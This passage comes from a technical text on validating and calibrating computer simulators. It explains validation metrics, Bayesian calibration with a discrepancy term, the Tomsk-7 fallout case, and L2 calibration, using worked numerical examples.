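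The calculation also shows that reducing the measurement uncertainty would help more than improving the numerical solution. A perfect numerical solution would reduce u_val only from 3 to 2.8, while halving the measurement uncertainty would reduce it to 2.4. The interval would then narrow to between 0.1 and 9.9, which is barely enough to establish that the simulator's prediction is too high.

The numerical uncertainty comes from the grid studies of the previous section, and the measurement uncertainty from an analysis of the instruments. For the input uncertainty, the analyst multiplies the uncertainty of each input by the sensitivity of the result to that input, then adds the squares of these products. In the drag-free formula, for example, the distance fallen after two seconds changes by 19.6 metres for each second of timing error, so a timing uncertainty of 0.02 seconds contributes 0.39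 metres. Alternatively, the analyst can use Monte Carlo runs, which vary the inputs randomly.

The simple sum of squares fails when the simulation and the data share a source of error. In Coleman's heat exchanger example, engineers calculate the heat flow from the measured inlet and outlet temperatures and also enter the measured inlet temperature in the simulator, so a faulty inlet thermometer would shift both S and D. The full standard has formulas for such cases.

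Without assuming a shape for the error distribution, Coleman draws only rough conclusions. If E is much larger than u_val, the model error is probably about E. If E is no larger than u_val, the model error is probably the same size as the other errors or smaller. The second result doesn't show that the model is accurate, because a careless experiment with a huge u_val would produce it too.

The method covers one quantity at one validation point, in a simulation of the experiment's conditions. A 2024 supplement, VVUQ 20.1, combines the discrepancies at several places or times, or in several quantities. Physicists who simulate fusion plasmas also have a combined score. *Validation of Hermes-3 turbulence simulations against the TCV-X21 diverted L-mode reference case* (2025) scales each difference by its uncertainty, weights the results, and merges them into a number between 0 for agreement and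 1 for disagreement. Such a score helps rank simulators on the same data, but it has no physical units, so an engineer can't compare it with a tolerance in degrees or newtons.

### Comparing whole distributions

Many real systems vary from one specimen or run to the next, and simulators can reproduce this variation by drawing their inputs at random. The analyst then has to compare two distributions. The area metric does this with cumulative distributions, which give the fraction of values at or below each x:

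d = ∫ |F(x) − S_n(x)| dx

F is the cumulative distribution of the simulated values, and S_n is the cumulative distribution of the n measurements. If a simulator produces 9, 10 and 11, and the experiment produces 10, 12 and 13, each value adds a step of one third to the curve of its distribution.

| Range of x | Simulated fraction | Measured fraction | Area between the curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
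| 10 to 11 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 11 to 12 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 12 to 13 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The total area is 5/3. When both lists have the same number of values, sorting them and averaging the differences between corresponding values gives the same answer, (1 + 2 + 2)/3.

Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg (2008), in *Validation of imprecise probability models*, favour this metric because it has the units of the measured quantity, requires no choices by the analyst and works even with a single measurement. If the prediction and the observation are both single numbers, it equals the difference between them. It can also reveal errors that comparing averages would miss. If the measurements were 7, 10 and 13, the averages would agree, but the area would be 4/3.

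The area metric is less sensitive to spread when the averages differ. In the first example the two curves never cross, so the area equals the difference between the averages, 11.67 − 10. A simulator that returned 10 every time would also score 5/3. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022), in *On the Application of the Area Metric to Validation Exercises*, found this problem in ASME's worked example, which compares the bending of ten nominally identical beams with a simulation. The averages differed by only 8.4 per cent, yet the area metric did not reflect the spread at all.

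They propose adding the difference between the averages to the area that remains after shifting the simulated values to remove that difference. The sum is 2.1 for the simulator that produced 9, 10 and 11, and 2.8 for the one that always returned 10, so it distinguishes the two simulators. Reporting the two parts separately would be more informative still, because a wrong average and a wrong spread may affect the decision differently.

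Small samples inflate the area. With one measurement from a normal distribution, the area averages 1.13 standard deviations even for a perfect simulator. To account for this, *A New Interval Area Metric for Model Validation With Limited Experimental Data* places bounds around the unknown true distribution at a stated confidence level and compares the simulator with those bounds.

The metric also does not depend on which prediction belongs to which measurement. Ferson and colleagues imagine a weather model that is half a year out of phase, so it predicts summer temperatures in winter. Over a whole year its temperatures have exactly the right distribution, so the area is zero, although nearly every daily forecast is wrong. If a model predicts individual events, an analyst should compare each prediction with its corresponding measurement.

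### Hypothesis tests and Bayesian comparison

A classical hypothesis test measures how surprising the data would be if the model's prediction were exactly right. The test statistic is the difference between the average measurement and the prediction, divided by the standard error of that average, which is the standard deviation of a single measurement divided by the square root of the number of measurements. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the prediction were right. By convention, the tester rejects the model if p is below 5 per cent.

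This procedure rewards bad experiments. The table shows two simulators of a quantity whose true value is 100, and an error of up to 5 is acceptable for the decision. For simplicity, the measurements average exactly 100 in both cases.

| | Poor simulator, noisy data | Useful simulator, plentiful data |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 120 | 100.5 |
| Standard deviation of one measurement | 30 | 5 |
| Number of measurements | 4 | 1,000 |
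| Standard error of the average | 15 | 0.16 |
| p-value | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| Test result | Passes | Fails |
| 95% interval for the simulator's error | −9 to 49 | 0.2 to 0.8 |

The poor simulator passes even though its error is four times the tolerance. It would pass in about three out of four repeats of the experiment. The useful simulator, with an error of a tenth of the tolerance, fails because a thousand measurements are enough to detect that the error isn't zero. Ling and Mahadevan point out that almost no model is exactly right, so with enough data a test of this kind will reject nearly all of them. The intervals in the last row lead to better decisions because they show that the useful simulator is clearly accurate enough and that the experiment on the poor one is too noisy to determine whether it is.

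Ling and Mahadevan also examine a reliability metric, the probability that the difference between prediction and observation is smaller than a chosen tolerance. In the V&V 20 example, with a difference of 5 and a combined uncertainty of 3, the probability is 0.84 for a tolerance of 8. If the uncertainty were 30, the probability would fall to 0.21. Noisy data therefore count against the simulator instead of in its favour. But the low figure doesn't show that the model is bad, since a perfect model would also score poorly against such data.

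Bayesian model comparison uses the Bayes factor B, which is the probability of the data under the first of two hypotheses divided by their probability under the second. If the two hypotheses were equally likely before the data were seen, the first now has a probability of B/(1 + B). For independent measurements, the analyst multiplies the Bayes factors.

The alternative is hard to specify. In the earlier example, the prediction was 105, with a combined uncertainty of 3, and the measurement was 100. If the alternative is that the value could be anywhere between 50 and 150, the Bayes factor is 3.3 and the model has a probability of 77 per cent. If the alternative is anywhere between 90 and 110, the factor is 0.66 and the probability falls to 40 per cent, even though the model and the data are the same. A vague alternative makes almost any model look good by comparison because it spreads its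 probability over many values that did not occur.

An analyst can reduce the other problem, the rejection of useful models, by testing whether the error is within a tolerance instead of whether it is zero. Ling and Mahadevan give a Bayesian version of this interval test. Roy and Oberkampf leave out both hypothesis tests and Bayes factors because they want to measure the distance between model and data. That is usually the right priority for someone who has to rely on a simulator, because they can compare the size of an error, unlike a pass-or-fail result, with a new tolerance when the decision changes.

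### Finding where the model fails

An overall comparison may also hide that a simulator works in one part of its range and fails in another. Soleimani, Barbillon and colleagues (2026), in *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation*, extend the Bayesian approach to look for such regions. They compare two descriptions of each observation, one using the code alone, without δ in the basic equation, and one that includes δ.

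One method treats the data as a mixture of two descriptions, the code alone and the code plus a discrepancy δ, instead of calculating a Bayes factor. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the code-alone description. A value near 1 favours the simulator as it stands, and a value near 0 means that it needs a correction. A Gaussian process represents δ. Both descriptions share the parameters θ and the noise level, so the method can use very vague priors for them, which cause trouble for Bayes factors. The simulator's output must be linear, or nearly linear, in θ.

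In each round, an algorithm assigns each observation to one of the descriptions, then draws new values for the discrepancy, parameters, noise and weight that are plausible given those assignments. It runs 10,000 rounds and discards the first 2,000. The fraction of the remaining rounds in which an observation is assigned to the second description estimates the probability that the observation needs a correction. In a second version, the user sets a threshold s, and the algorithm assigns an observation to the code alone whenever the discrepancy there is smaller than s.

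Soleimani and colleagues first tested this on synthetic ball drops, in sets of 50 with 45 observations each. When they generated the data without a discrepancy, α was mostly near 1, with a smaller second peak because the code with a discrepancy close to zero fits such data equally well. When the data included a discrepancy, α was near 0, except when the correlation length was only a hundredth of the time range, which makes the discrepancy look like random noise.

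They then added a discrepancy only after the twentieth observation. Without the threshold, the method wrongly indicated a need for correction along the whole fall, even when they fixed g at its true value. With a threshold of 0.3, three times the standard deviation of the noise, it located the change sharply. But when the method also estimated g, the location was no longer clear, because a change in g can account for part of the discrepancy.

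In a real experiment with a blue basketball, the drag-free model with g fixed at 9.8 m/s² needed a correction everywhere without a threshold. The estimated starting height was also too large, at about 49 metres, because an early negative discrepancy could compensate for it. With the threshold, the model was adequate up to about the seventeenth observation and needed a correction after that, as one would expect from drag. The estimated starting height fell to a more plausible 46.6 metres. The reported results for this ball were qualitatively similar when g was left free.

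The threshold is the most useful part of the method because it lets the user test whether a discrepancy is large enough to matter, not just whether one exists. But the user chooses the threshold, and so decides where "adequate" ends and "inadequate" begins. That choice should depend on the decision the simulator will inform. Here the threshold was based on the size of the noise, which is a reasonable guide to how small a discrepancy the data can detect but not to how large a discrepancy an engineer can tolerate.

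### What validation can establish

Researchers have long disagreed about whether models can be validated. Rykiel (1996) found that, among ecologists and others, some considered validation essential, some considered it impossible, and some held that models can only be invalidated. Oreskes and colleagues made the best-known argument that validation is impossible. They wrote when the US government was using models of groundwater and rock chemistry to assess a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

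They first argue that models of natural systems are open, meaning they depend on inputs and assumptions that nobody can fully check. A groundwater model needs the permeability of blocks of rock metres or kilometres across, but most measurements come from much smaller samples. If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the theory or in one of these inputs or assumptions. If it succeeds, other models might have produced the same result, or two errors might have cancelled. Concluding from a successful prediction that the model is true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Someone who promises to stay at home if it rains may also stay at home in sunshine, so finding them at home doesn't prove that it is raining.

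Successful predictions can still make a model more probable, especially if they are numerous and varied. Oreskes and colleagues call this confirmation and regard it as a matter of degree. They also cite a review of five groundwater models that scientists had checked against later events. None had predicted those events accurately, and some had been fitted to records too short to contain the full range of natural conditions.

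Engineers reply that they claim only that a model is accurate enough for its intended use, not that it is true. SCEC's *Inference Spiral of System Science*, a presentation on earthquake modelling, similarly defines a validated model as credible and usable for forecasting, and explicitly not as true. The philosopher Weisberg adds in *Validating Idealized Models* that many models contain deliberate simplifications, so a theory about confirming the truth of hypotheses is a poor guide to judging them. For example, users of the drag-free formula know it is false, but it is accurate to about one per cent for half-second drops.

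This reply refutes the claim that validation is impossible. Engineers can measure a model's error, with an uncertainty, for a stated quantity under stated conditions, even if the model isn't true. The reply is much weaker once the conditions change, as they did for the Pegasus models on the X-43A flight. Two errors that cancel in the laboratory may not cancel in use, and no metric calculated from the laboratory data can rule that out.

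Oreskes and colleagues also anticipated the argument that a model only has to be adequate for its intended use, and they ask who decides what is adequate. They quote a hydrologist's suggestion that when a model can't predict a quantity accurately enough, modelers may have to choose a more attainable performance criterion. A developer could make almost any simulator "valid" this way. Engineers can guard against this by fixing the quantity, the conditions and the tolerance before anyone sees the comparison, and by letting the people who will bear the consequences of an error set the tolerance.

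## Calibrating a simulator while allowing for its errors

Calibrating the drag-free ball simulator without allowing for its discrepancy gave a value of g that was wrong by about a quarter, with a narrow error bar. How much such an error matters depends on the purpose of the calibration. Some parameters exist only for tuning, so nobody needs their true values, but others are physical quantities that engineers may want to use in another model. The analyst may also want to predict the real system, within or outside the range of the data.

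### Fitting a wrong model

O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, illustrates the problem with an imaginary device called the simple machine, which he had studied at length with Brynjarsdóttir. The machine turns an amount of effort x into an amount of work. The simulator assumes an ideal machine whose output is θx, where θ is its efficiency. The real machine also has friction, and its output is

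ζ(x) = 0.65x / (1 + x/20)

The true value of θ is 0.65, the slope of this curve at very small efforts. At x = 4 the real machine delivers 2.17 units of work, compared with 2.60 for a machine without friction.

Suppose an engineer takes 61 evenly spaced readings between x = 0.2 and x = 4, each with a random error of standard deviation 0.01, and fits the simulator by least squares. The estimate, θ = Σxy / Σx², is about 0.566. Its standard error, 0.01 / √Σx², is about 0.0005, so the true value is more than 150 standard errors away. At x = 6 the fitted simulator predicts 3.40, with a stated uncertainty of 0.003, but the real output is 3.00.

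More readings would only shrink the error bar around the wrong value. That value depends on where the readings lie, as O'Hagan found with noisier data. The table gives his estimates of θ and their standard deviations.

| Range of x | 11 readings | 91 readings | Unlimited readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.565 |
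| 2 to 6 | 0.533 ± 0.023 | 0.528 ± 0.007 | 0.529 |

When a straight line is fitted to a curve, the best slope depends on which part of the curve is used. With 91 readings, the estimates for low and high efforts clearly disagree, which would alert a careful engineer, but with 11 readings all three estimates agree within their error bars, so nothing looks wrong.

O'Hagan's other example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator has two parameters, the initial heating rate and a cooling constant, and its description of the cooling is slightly wrong. When he fitted it to 91 readings from the first unit of time, it predicted a peak temperature of 19.4 ± 1.6, while the real peak was 12.2. Fitting it to readings up to time 4, which included the peak, brought the prediction to 11.85 ± 0.08, much closer but still four standard deviations too low.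 Although these readings improved the prediction, they made the estimated heating rate less accurate, raising it from 10.6 to 12.8 when the true value was 10.

### The Kennedy–O'Hagan model

Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed estimating the parameters and the discrepancy together. Their full model adds one quantity to the basic equation:

y_i = ρη(x_i, θ) + δ(x_i) + ε_i

The subscript i numbers the observations, and λ is the variance of the measurement errors. The real system's behaviour, without measurement error, is ζ(x) = ρη(x, θ) + δ(x).

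The new quantity ρ is a scale factor (not a correlation, as in the emulator formulas). It allows for a simulator that has the right pattern of highs and lows but varies too much or too little. Sung and Tuo's *A review on computer model calibration* notes that most later papers set ρ to 1. In the simple machine, ρ can't be estimated separately from θ, because the scaled output depends on them only through their product, ρθ.

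The discrepancy δ has a Gaussian process prior with mean μ and the covariance function k described earlier, which has standard deviation σ and correlation length ℓ. The analyst runs a fast simulator directly, but a slow one requires an emulator, which is a separate Gaussian process over both x and θ. The analyst assumes that the emulator is independent of δ.

The likelihood is the probability of the observations for given values of the unknowns. For a fast simulator, the analyst first subtracts what the simulator and the mean discrepancy explain:

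r = y − ρη(θ) − μ

The likelihood is then

p(y | θ, φ) ∝ |K + λI|^(−1/2) exp[−½ rᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹r]

where φ stands for all the unknowns other than θ, namely ρ, λ, μ, σ and ℓ. The matrix K holds the covariances of the discrepancy between each pair of observations. The term λI adds the measurement variance to each observation separately, because measurement errors at different points are independent.

If K were zero, maximising this likelihood over θ would be ordinary least squares. K changes the fit because it makes neighbouring errors correlated. Suppose two nearby readings have discrepancies with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, and measurement error is negligible. If the simulator is too low by 0.1 at both, the exponential is about 13,000 times larger than if it is too low by 0.1 at one and too high by 0.1 at the other. The errors are the same size in both cases, but a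 smooth discrepancy rarely changes that much between nearby readings.

When the simulator is slow, the analyst writes a joint likelihood for the simulator runs and the observations. The emulator gives the covariances among the runs and contributes to those among the observations.

Bayes' theorem combines the likelihood with the priors to give the posterior, the distribution of the unknowns in the light of the data:

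p(θ, φ | y) ∝ p(y | θ, φ) p(θ) p(φ)

For given values of θ and φ, the prediction of the real system at new conditions x is a normal distribution with

mean = ρη(x, θ) + μ + kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹r

variance = σ² − kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k

where k holds the covariances between the discrepancy at x and at the observed points. The last term of the mean is a local correction learned from the errors at nearby observations. Several correlation lengths from the data, k is close to zero and the correction disappears. The prediction there is simply the calibrated simulator plus a constant, with an error bar of σ. The analyst finally averages these predictions over the posterior, so that uncertainty about θ also widens the error bars.

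### Carrying out the calibration

1. Choose the parameters to calibrate and write down a prior for each. For a physical parameter, the prior should come from separate measurements or expert judgement, not from the calibration data.
2. Write down what is known about the discrepancy, including its likely size, how quickly it might change with x, and any sign or shape that physics implies.
3. Estimate the measurement error from the spread of repeated readings, which the discrepancy doesn't affect.
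4. If the simulator is slow, fit and test an emulator over the whole range of x and θ.
5. Sample from the posterior. The usual tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a program that repeatedly proposes a small change to the unknowns. In its simplest form it accepts any change that raises the posterior probability and only some of those that lower it, so that over many steps it visits each region in proportion to its probability.
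6. Calculate a prediction for each sampled set of values and combine them.

The third step matters because a rapidly varying discrepancy is hard to distinguish from noise without repeat observations. mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, part of the documentation for an emulation package, compares two data sets. One has only 11 observations, so estimates of the discrepancy's properties are likely to be imprecise without good prior information. The other comes from spot welding and has ten repeats at each of 12 settings, so it should give fairly precise estimates of both the discrepancy's properties and the measurement error.

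Analysts can fit all the unknowns at once or in stages. A joint fit samples the emulator's settings, the discrepancy's settings and θ together, using both the simulator runs and the observations. This accounts for every uncertainty in the model, but Sung and Tuo warn that it can be too slow for large data sets. The sampler may also explore the posterior poorly, because changes in the emulator can partly offset changes in the discrepancy.

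Kennedy and O'Hagan worked in stages, first estimating the emulator's settings from the simulator runs alone, then estimating ρ, λ and the discrepancy's settings from the observations. They held these values fixed when calculating the posterior for θ, so the error bar on θ leaves out the uncertainty in them. In the modular approach that Sung and Tuo describe, the analyst also fits the emulator to the simulator runs first, then uses its predictions in place of the simulator for the rest of the calibration.

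For example, an emulator might predict 10, with a standard deviation of 1, at a setting where nobody has run the simulator, while a precise experiment there gives 13. If the discrepancy has a prior mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, a joint fit raises the emulator's prediction by 0.6 and attributes the other 2.4 to the discrepancy. If the analyst has set that standard deviation too low, at 0.5, the joint fit raises the prediction by 2.4 instead. This implies that the simulator would return 12.4, although the only evidence for the increase comes from the experiment. A modular fit, which is done in stages, leaves the emulator's prediction at 10.

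Modular fitting is therefore usually safer, since only simulator runs show directly what the simulator would return. But if the analyst treats the emulator's mean prediction as exact, the result leaves out the emulator's uncertainty. The analyst can account for this uncertainty by including the emulator's variance in the likelihood, or reduce it by running the simulator near the most probable values of θ.

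### Radioactive fallout from Tomsk-7

Kennedy and O'Hagan tried their method on a real accident. On 6 April 1993 an explosion at the Tomsk-7 chemical plant in Russia released radioactive material over the surrounding forest. In September, a helicopter survey measured how much ruthenium-106 had settled on the ground.

Their simulator was a Gaussian plume model, a formula in which a steady wind carries material away from the source and the material spreads sideways in a bell-shaped curve. It runs almost instantly, so they needed no emulator. They calibrated the logarithms of two parameters, the amount released and the deposition velocity, which measures how fast material settles on the ground. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board supplied the prior means. The prior variances were 5, so one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about nine if the logarithms are natural. The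 conditions x were the distances downwind and across the wind, and the discrepancy had a separate correlation length in each direction.

Kennedy and O'Hagan had 695 measurements. They used 10, 15, 20 or 25 of them to predict the deposition at 670 other locations by three methods. The first interpolated between the measurements with a Gaussian process and ignored the plume model. The second fitted the plume model by least squares and ignored its discrepancy. The full method combined the plume model with a Gaussian process for the discrepancy, so comparing it with the other two tests whether each part improves the predictions.

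The two statisticians later ran a version of the method for a project on food safety after nuclear accidents, when officials have to decide within days where to ban the sale of food, usually with few measurements. *Statistical Estimation and Characterisation Techniques for Use during Accident Response (SECTAR)* (Higgins, Burge and colleagues, 2005) reports trials on random subsets of 20, 40 and 60 readings from the Tomsk survey. The Bayesian method did little better than the simplest alternative, a standard plume model with the amount released adjusted by least squares. It was slightly less accurate than the simple fit in the middle of the plume and slightly more accurate at the edge, where readings fell below the detector's limit.

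Higgins and colleagues attribute this result to the plume model's good fit at Tomsk, which left little for a discrepancy term to correct. The two uncertain parameters also mainly scaled the predicted deposition up or down, much as the simple fit did. The Bayesian version worked with logarithms, which gave the low readings at the edge more influence and made it less accurate in the centre. That may be a reasonable trade-off for a food ban, because the restricted area's boundary lies at or beyond the plume's edge. Ordinary interpolation was particularly poor at the edge, where it had few readings, so it relied on high values from the centre and overestimated the contamination.

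The plume model is much less adequate for the 1957 fire at Windscale in England. The fire burned for about two days while the wind changed, and the material spread over both hills and coastal plain. A plume model with a single wind direction can't reproduce the resulting pattern. Higgins and colleagues explain that when the simulator is this poor, the method gives it little weight and relies mainly on interpolation between measurements. That protects predictions near the measurements from a bad simulator, but predictions in areas without measurements have little to support them.

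### The simple machine with a discrepancy term

O'Hagan next gave the simple machine's discrepancy a vague prior, a Gaussian process with mean zero and no information about friction. The posterior for θ became much wider, and more data no longer narrowed it around a wrong value, but it still missed 0.65. Predictions at x = 1.5, within the range of the data, were accurate and improved with more readings. The prediction at x = 6 was acceptable but didn't improve with more data between 0 and 4. Predictions got worse at larger x.

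The estimate of θ stays uncertain because of a lack of identifiability. For any value of θ, some discrepancy makes the sum of simulator and discrepancy match the real machine exactly. Unlimited readings would reveal the real curve between 0 and 4 but not how to divide it between θx and δ(x), so the division depends on the priors. Wilkinson and Lanyon (2023), in *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models*, offer a rule of thumb that a discrepancy term can correct a simulator's predictions, but correcting its parameter estimates is much harder. (Some methods avoid the ambiguity by redefining θ or constraining δ.)

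O'Hagan then added to the model what an engineer would know about friction. With no effort there is no loss, so δ(0) = 0. At very small efforts the machine is almost ideal, so the slope of δ at zero is also zero. Losses grow with effort, so he required δ to be falling at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. He concludes that better knowledge of the discrepancy improves the chance of finding the true physical parameter. It can also improve extrapolation, but only if the knowledge holds outside the range of the data.

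The table shows the effect for four exact readings of the machine, at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, with no prior preference for any θ. The vague prior has a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation length of 1. The informed prior is a simpler version of O'Hagan's. It sets δ(x) = x²g(x), where g is a Gaussian process with mean zero, a standard deviation of 0.03 and a correlation length of 2. This makes the loss and its slope zero at x = 0 but doesn't fix the sign of the loss. The error bars are one standard deviation.

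| | θ | Output at x = 2.5 | Output at x = 6 | Output at x = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real machine | 0.650 | 1.444 | 3.00 | 4.88 |
| No discrepancy | 0.558 | 1.395 | 3.35 | 6.69 |
| Vague prior | 0.549 ± 0.047 | 1.448 ± 0.020 | 3.28 ± 0.32 | 6.59 ± 0.60 |
| Informed prior | 0.639 ± 0.015 | 1.444 ± 0.002 | 3.15 ± 0.59 | 7.7 ± 4.3 |

Both priors nearly remove the error at x = 2.5, but only the informed prior gives a good estimate of θ, because it rules out a discrepancy that is already large at small efforts. The vague prior's estimate is no better than the estimate made without a discrepancy term, although its error bar better reflects the uncertainty in θ.

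Outside the data, the vague prior is misleading. At x = 12 its prediction is almost three standard deviations too high, because the Gaussian process's estimate of the discrepancy has returned to around zero while the true discrepancy has kept growing. The informed prior allows the losses to grow with the square of the effort. Its error bar at x = 12 covers the truth but is too wide to be useful. To narrow it, the engineer would need to know how friction behaves at high effort, which readings below x = 4 can't establish.

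The engineer also needs outside knowledge to set the size of the discrepancy. Had the engineer estimated the vague prior's standard deviation from the four readings by the usual formula, the result would have been 0.06 instead of 0.2. The error bar on θ would then have been 0.014, and the true value would have been seven standard deviations away. The 0.06 is too small because θ has already absorbed much of the discrepancy. A staged fit that holds such an estimate fixed can therefore be almost as overconfident as a fit that ignores the discrepancy.

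### Checking a finished calibration

Anyone who relies on a calibrated simulator should check how much its results change under other reasonable priors. If the correlation length of the vague prior doubles from 1 to 2, the estimate of θ falls from 0.549 to 0.531, and with the informed prior it is 0.639. The prediction at x = 2.5 stays between 1.444 and 1.448 in all three cases. An engineer could safely use that prediction but should not quote θ without saying which prior produced it. Doubling the vague prior's standard deviation leaves the estimate of θ at 0.549 but doubles its error bar, so the stated uncertainty also depends partly on the choice of prior.

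Another check is to predict observations that were not used in the calibration. When the simulator was fitted to 61 readings with no discrepancy term, even a few held-out readings would have revealed the problem, because near x = 2 the fitted simulator is 0.05 too low, five times the standard deviation of the measurement error. Held-out readings also test the error bars, as held-out runs do for an emulator, if the error bars include the measurement error.

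What the test can detect depends on which readings are held out. Readings picked at random usually have close neighbours in the calibration data, so they test interpolation. A calibration with a vague discrepancy prior can pass such a test and still give a wrong θ and a bad prediction at x = 12. If the simulator will be used at high effort, the analyst should hold out all the readings at the top of the range and predict them from the rest, although this still tests the predictions only under conditions that someone has measured.

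If θ is a physical constant, data sets from different conditions should also give compatible estimates of it. Wilkinson and Lanyon list incompatible estimates as a sign that the simulator is wrong, along with overconfident or physically implausible ones. The simple machine's estimates for low and high efforts were incompatible when each data set had 91 readings but compatible when each had 11, so agreement between small data sets is weak evidence that a simulator is right.

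Another warning sign is a parameter estimate at the edge of its allowed range. If an analyst calibrates the drag-free ball model with g limited to between 9.7 and 9.9, nearly all the posterior probability concentrates near 9.7, because the best fit without limits was 7.48. The limit keeps the estimate physically sensible, but this concentration shows that g is compensating for something missing from the model. Adding the missing physics or a discrepancy term is better than widening the limits, which would improve the fit but make g less accurate. If the posterior instead looks just like the prior, the data have added almost nothing to what the analyst assumed about the parameter.

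History matching, which Sung and Tuo describe as an alternative to full calibration, tests this explicitly. The analyst divides the difference between the observation and the simulator's output by the combined standard deviation of the measurement error, the discrepancy and any emulator error. A common rule discards parameter values that give a result above 3. After 3.8 seconds the real ball has fallen 48.7 metres, while the drag-free model with g = 9.7 gives 70.0. If the analyst had set the discrepancy's standard deviation to 5 metres, the result would be 4.3, and every larger g would give a higher one. If the rule discards every permitted value, either the limits on the parameter are wrong or the simulator's error is larger than the analyst assumed.

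Finally, the analyst should plot the estimated discrepancy against each condition, including conditions that the simulator leaves out. With the vague prior, the discrepancies at the simple machine's four readings are 0.07, 0.08, 0.05 and −0.03. The fitted simulator is too low at the first three readings and too high at x = 4, as expected if θ is compensating for losses that grow with effort. At Tomsk, the real plume was wider than the simulated one even after experts had adjusted the parameters, so the model would tend to underestimate contamination at the edges. Wilkinson and Lanyon suggest using such patterns to improve the simulator and then repeating the calibration. A discrepancy term is most useful for error that cannot be removed from the simulator in the time available.

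## Separating wrong parameters from wrong physics

A discrepancy term can correct a simulator's predictions and still leave its parameters wrong, as it did for the simple machine. A line of algebra explains why. For any parameter value θ, take the difference between the real behaviour ζ(x) and the simulator's output:

δ_θ(x) = ζ(x) − η(x, θ)

For any parameter value θ, the discrepancy δ_θ(x) is the real value ζ(x) minus the simulator's output η(x, θ). Any value of θ therefore reproduces reality exactly once its own discrepancy function is added. For example, a real ball dropped from rest falls 48.7 metres in 3.8 seconds. The drag-free formula predicts 70.8 metres if g is 9.81 m/s² and 54.0 metres if g is 7.48 m/s², so adding a discrepancy of −22.1 metres in the first case or −5.3 metres in the second gives the correct distance.

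Even with unlimited exact readings, which would reveal ζ, Bayes' theorem gives only

p(θ | ζ) ∝ p(θ) × p_δ(ζ − η(θ))

The first factor is the prior for θ, and the second is the prior density of the discrepancy that that value of θ would require. The analyst chose both priors before seeing the readings, so any estimate of θ depends partly on an assumption about the discrepancy.

The settings of the discrepancy's Gaussian process are ambiguous too. Over a limited range, a large discrepancy with a long correlation length can look much like a smaller one with a short correlation length. Soleimani and colleagues gave their algorithm the exact discrepancy in each simulated data set, and it still had trouble recovering the settings that generated the discrepancy. They attribute this to limited identifiability rather than a coding mistake.

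### When the ambiguity matters

Failing to separate wrong parameters from wrong physics hardly affects interpolation. Where readings are dense, they determine the sum of simulator output and discrepancy, which is all the analyst needs. Sung and Tuo note that the Kennedy–O'Hagan method can predict the real system consistently despite its trouble estimating the parameters θ.

The ambiguity matters when somebody uses θ on its own. An engineer who put g = 7.48 into the formula for a pendulum would overestimate its period by about 15 per cent, because the discrepancy that corrected the falling-ball simulator doesn't apply to the pendulum. The ambiguity also matters when researchers compare estimates from different experiments, or predict beyond the data, where the Gaussian process stops correcting the simulator. Kennedy and O'Hagan warned that it is dangerous to treat calibrated values as the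 true physical ones.

### L2 calibration

One remedy is to define θ so that data can determine its value. In *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models*, Tuo and Wu (2015) first worked out which value the Kennedy–O'Hagan method approaches as noise-free measurements fill the input range. They used a simplified version of the method with a fast simulator, a fixed covariance function and maximum likelihood. The limit depends on the covariance function, because the method penalises a discrepancy for varying rapidly as well as for being large.

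One example compares three codes for x between −1 and 1. The first has a smooth error with a root mean square of 3.2. The third has the error sin 2πx, which has a root mean square of 0.7 and is smaller than the first code's error everywhere. With 11 readings, the method's penalty is 12.6 for the first code and 17,979 for the third, so it picks the first.

Tuo and Wu call this the wrong choice, and they are right if the user will run the code without correcting its output. The choice is easier to defend if the user will add the estimated discrepancy to the output, because a few measurements are enough to correct a smooth error.

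They propose defining the best parameter value as the one that minimises the squared distance to reality over the whole range of conditions:

θ* = argmin ∫ (ζ(x) − η(x, θ))² dx

Mathematicians call the square root of this integral the L2 norm of the difference, hence the name L2 calibration. *Efficient Calibration for Imperfect Computer Models* (Tuo and Wu, 2015) gives a two-step method for estimating θ* from noisy readings. The analyst first fits a smooth curve to the readings without using the simulator, then chooses the θ that brings the simulator closest to this curve. The proof assumes that the integral has a single minimum, that the readings are taken at points drawn uniformly at random from the range, and that any emulator error is negligible.

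The method was tested on an imperfect simulator whose L2 value is −0.179, using 1,000 simulated data sets of 51 readings each. The table gives the average estimates and their standard deviations.

| Method | Noise variance 0.1 | Noise variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 calibration | −0.179 ± 0.003 | −0.177 ± 0.071 |
| Least squares | −0.177 ± 0.003 | −0.168 ± 0.106 |
| Kennedy–O'Hagan (maximum likelihood) | −0.122 ± 0.007 | 0.003 ± 0.324 |

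The comparison favours the first two methods because they target the L2 value and the third, Kennedy–O'Hagan, does not. When the simulator was perfect, all three methods had the same target, and at the higher noise level the Kennedy–O'Hagan estimate had about half the mean squared error of the other two.

Ordinary least squares approaches the same θ* if the readings cover the range evenly. It takes less computation than L2 calibration and needs no tuning, but when the simulator is imperfect its estimates vary more in large samples. L2 calibration needs enough readings to fit the curve from the data alone, which becomes difficult when many conditions vary. Its basic version also gives no probability distribution for θ or for predictions.

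A more serious limitation, for anyone who wants a physical constant, is that the L2 value may be far from it, as *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) warns. For the falling ball, the L2 value of g is 8.87 over drops of up to two seconds and 7.20 over drops of up to four. Both are correct by definition, but neither is the acceleration due to gravity. The value also changes if the analyst weights some conditions more than others, so a report should state the range and the weighting along with θ.

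### Orthogonal Gaussian processes

Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, built a similar definition into the Kennedy–O'Hagan model. At the minimum of the squared distance, a small change in θ no longer reduces it, so the derivative is zero:

∫ (∂η(x, θ*)/∂θ) δ(x) dx = 0

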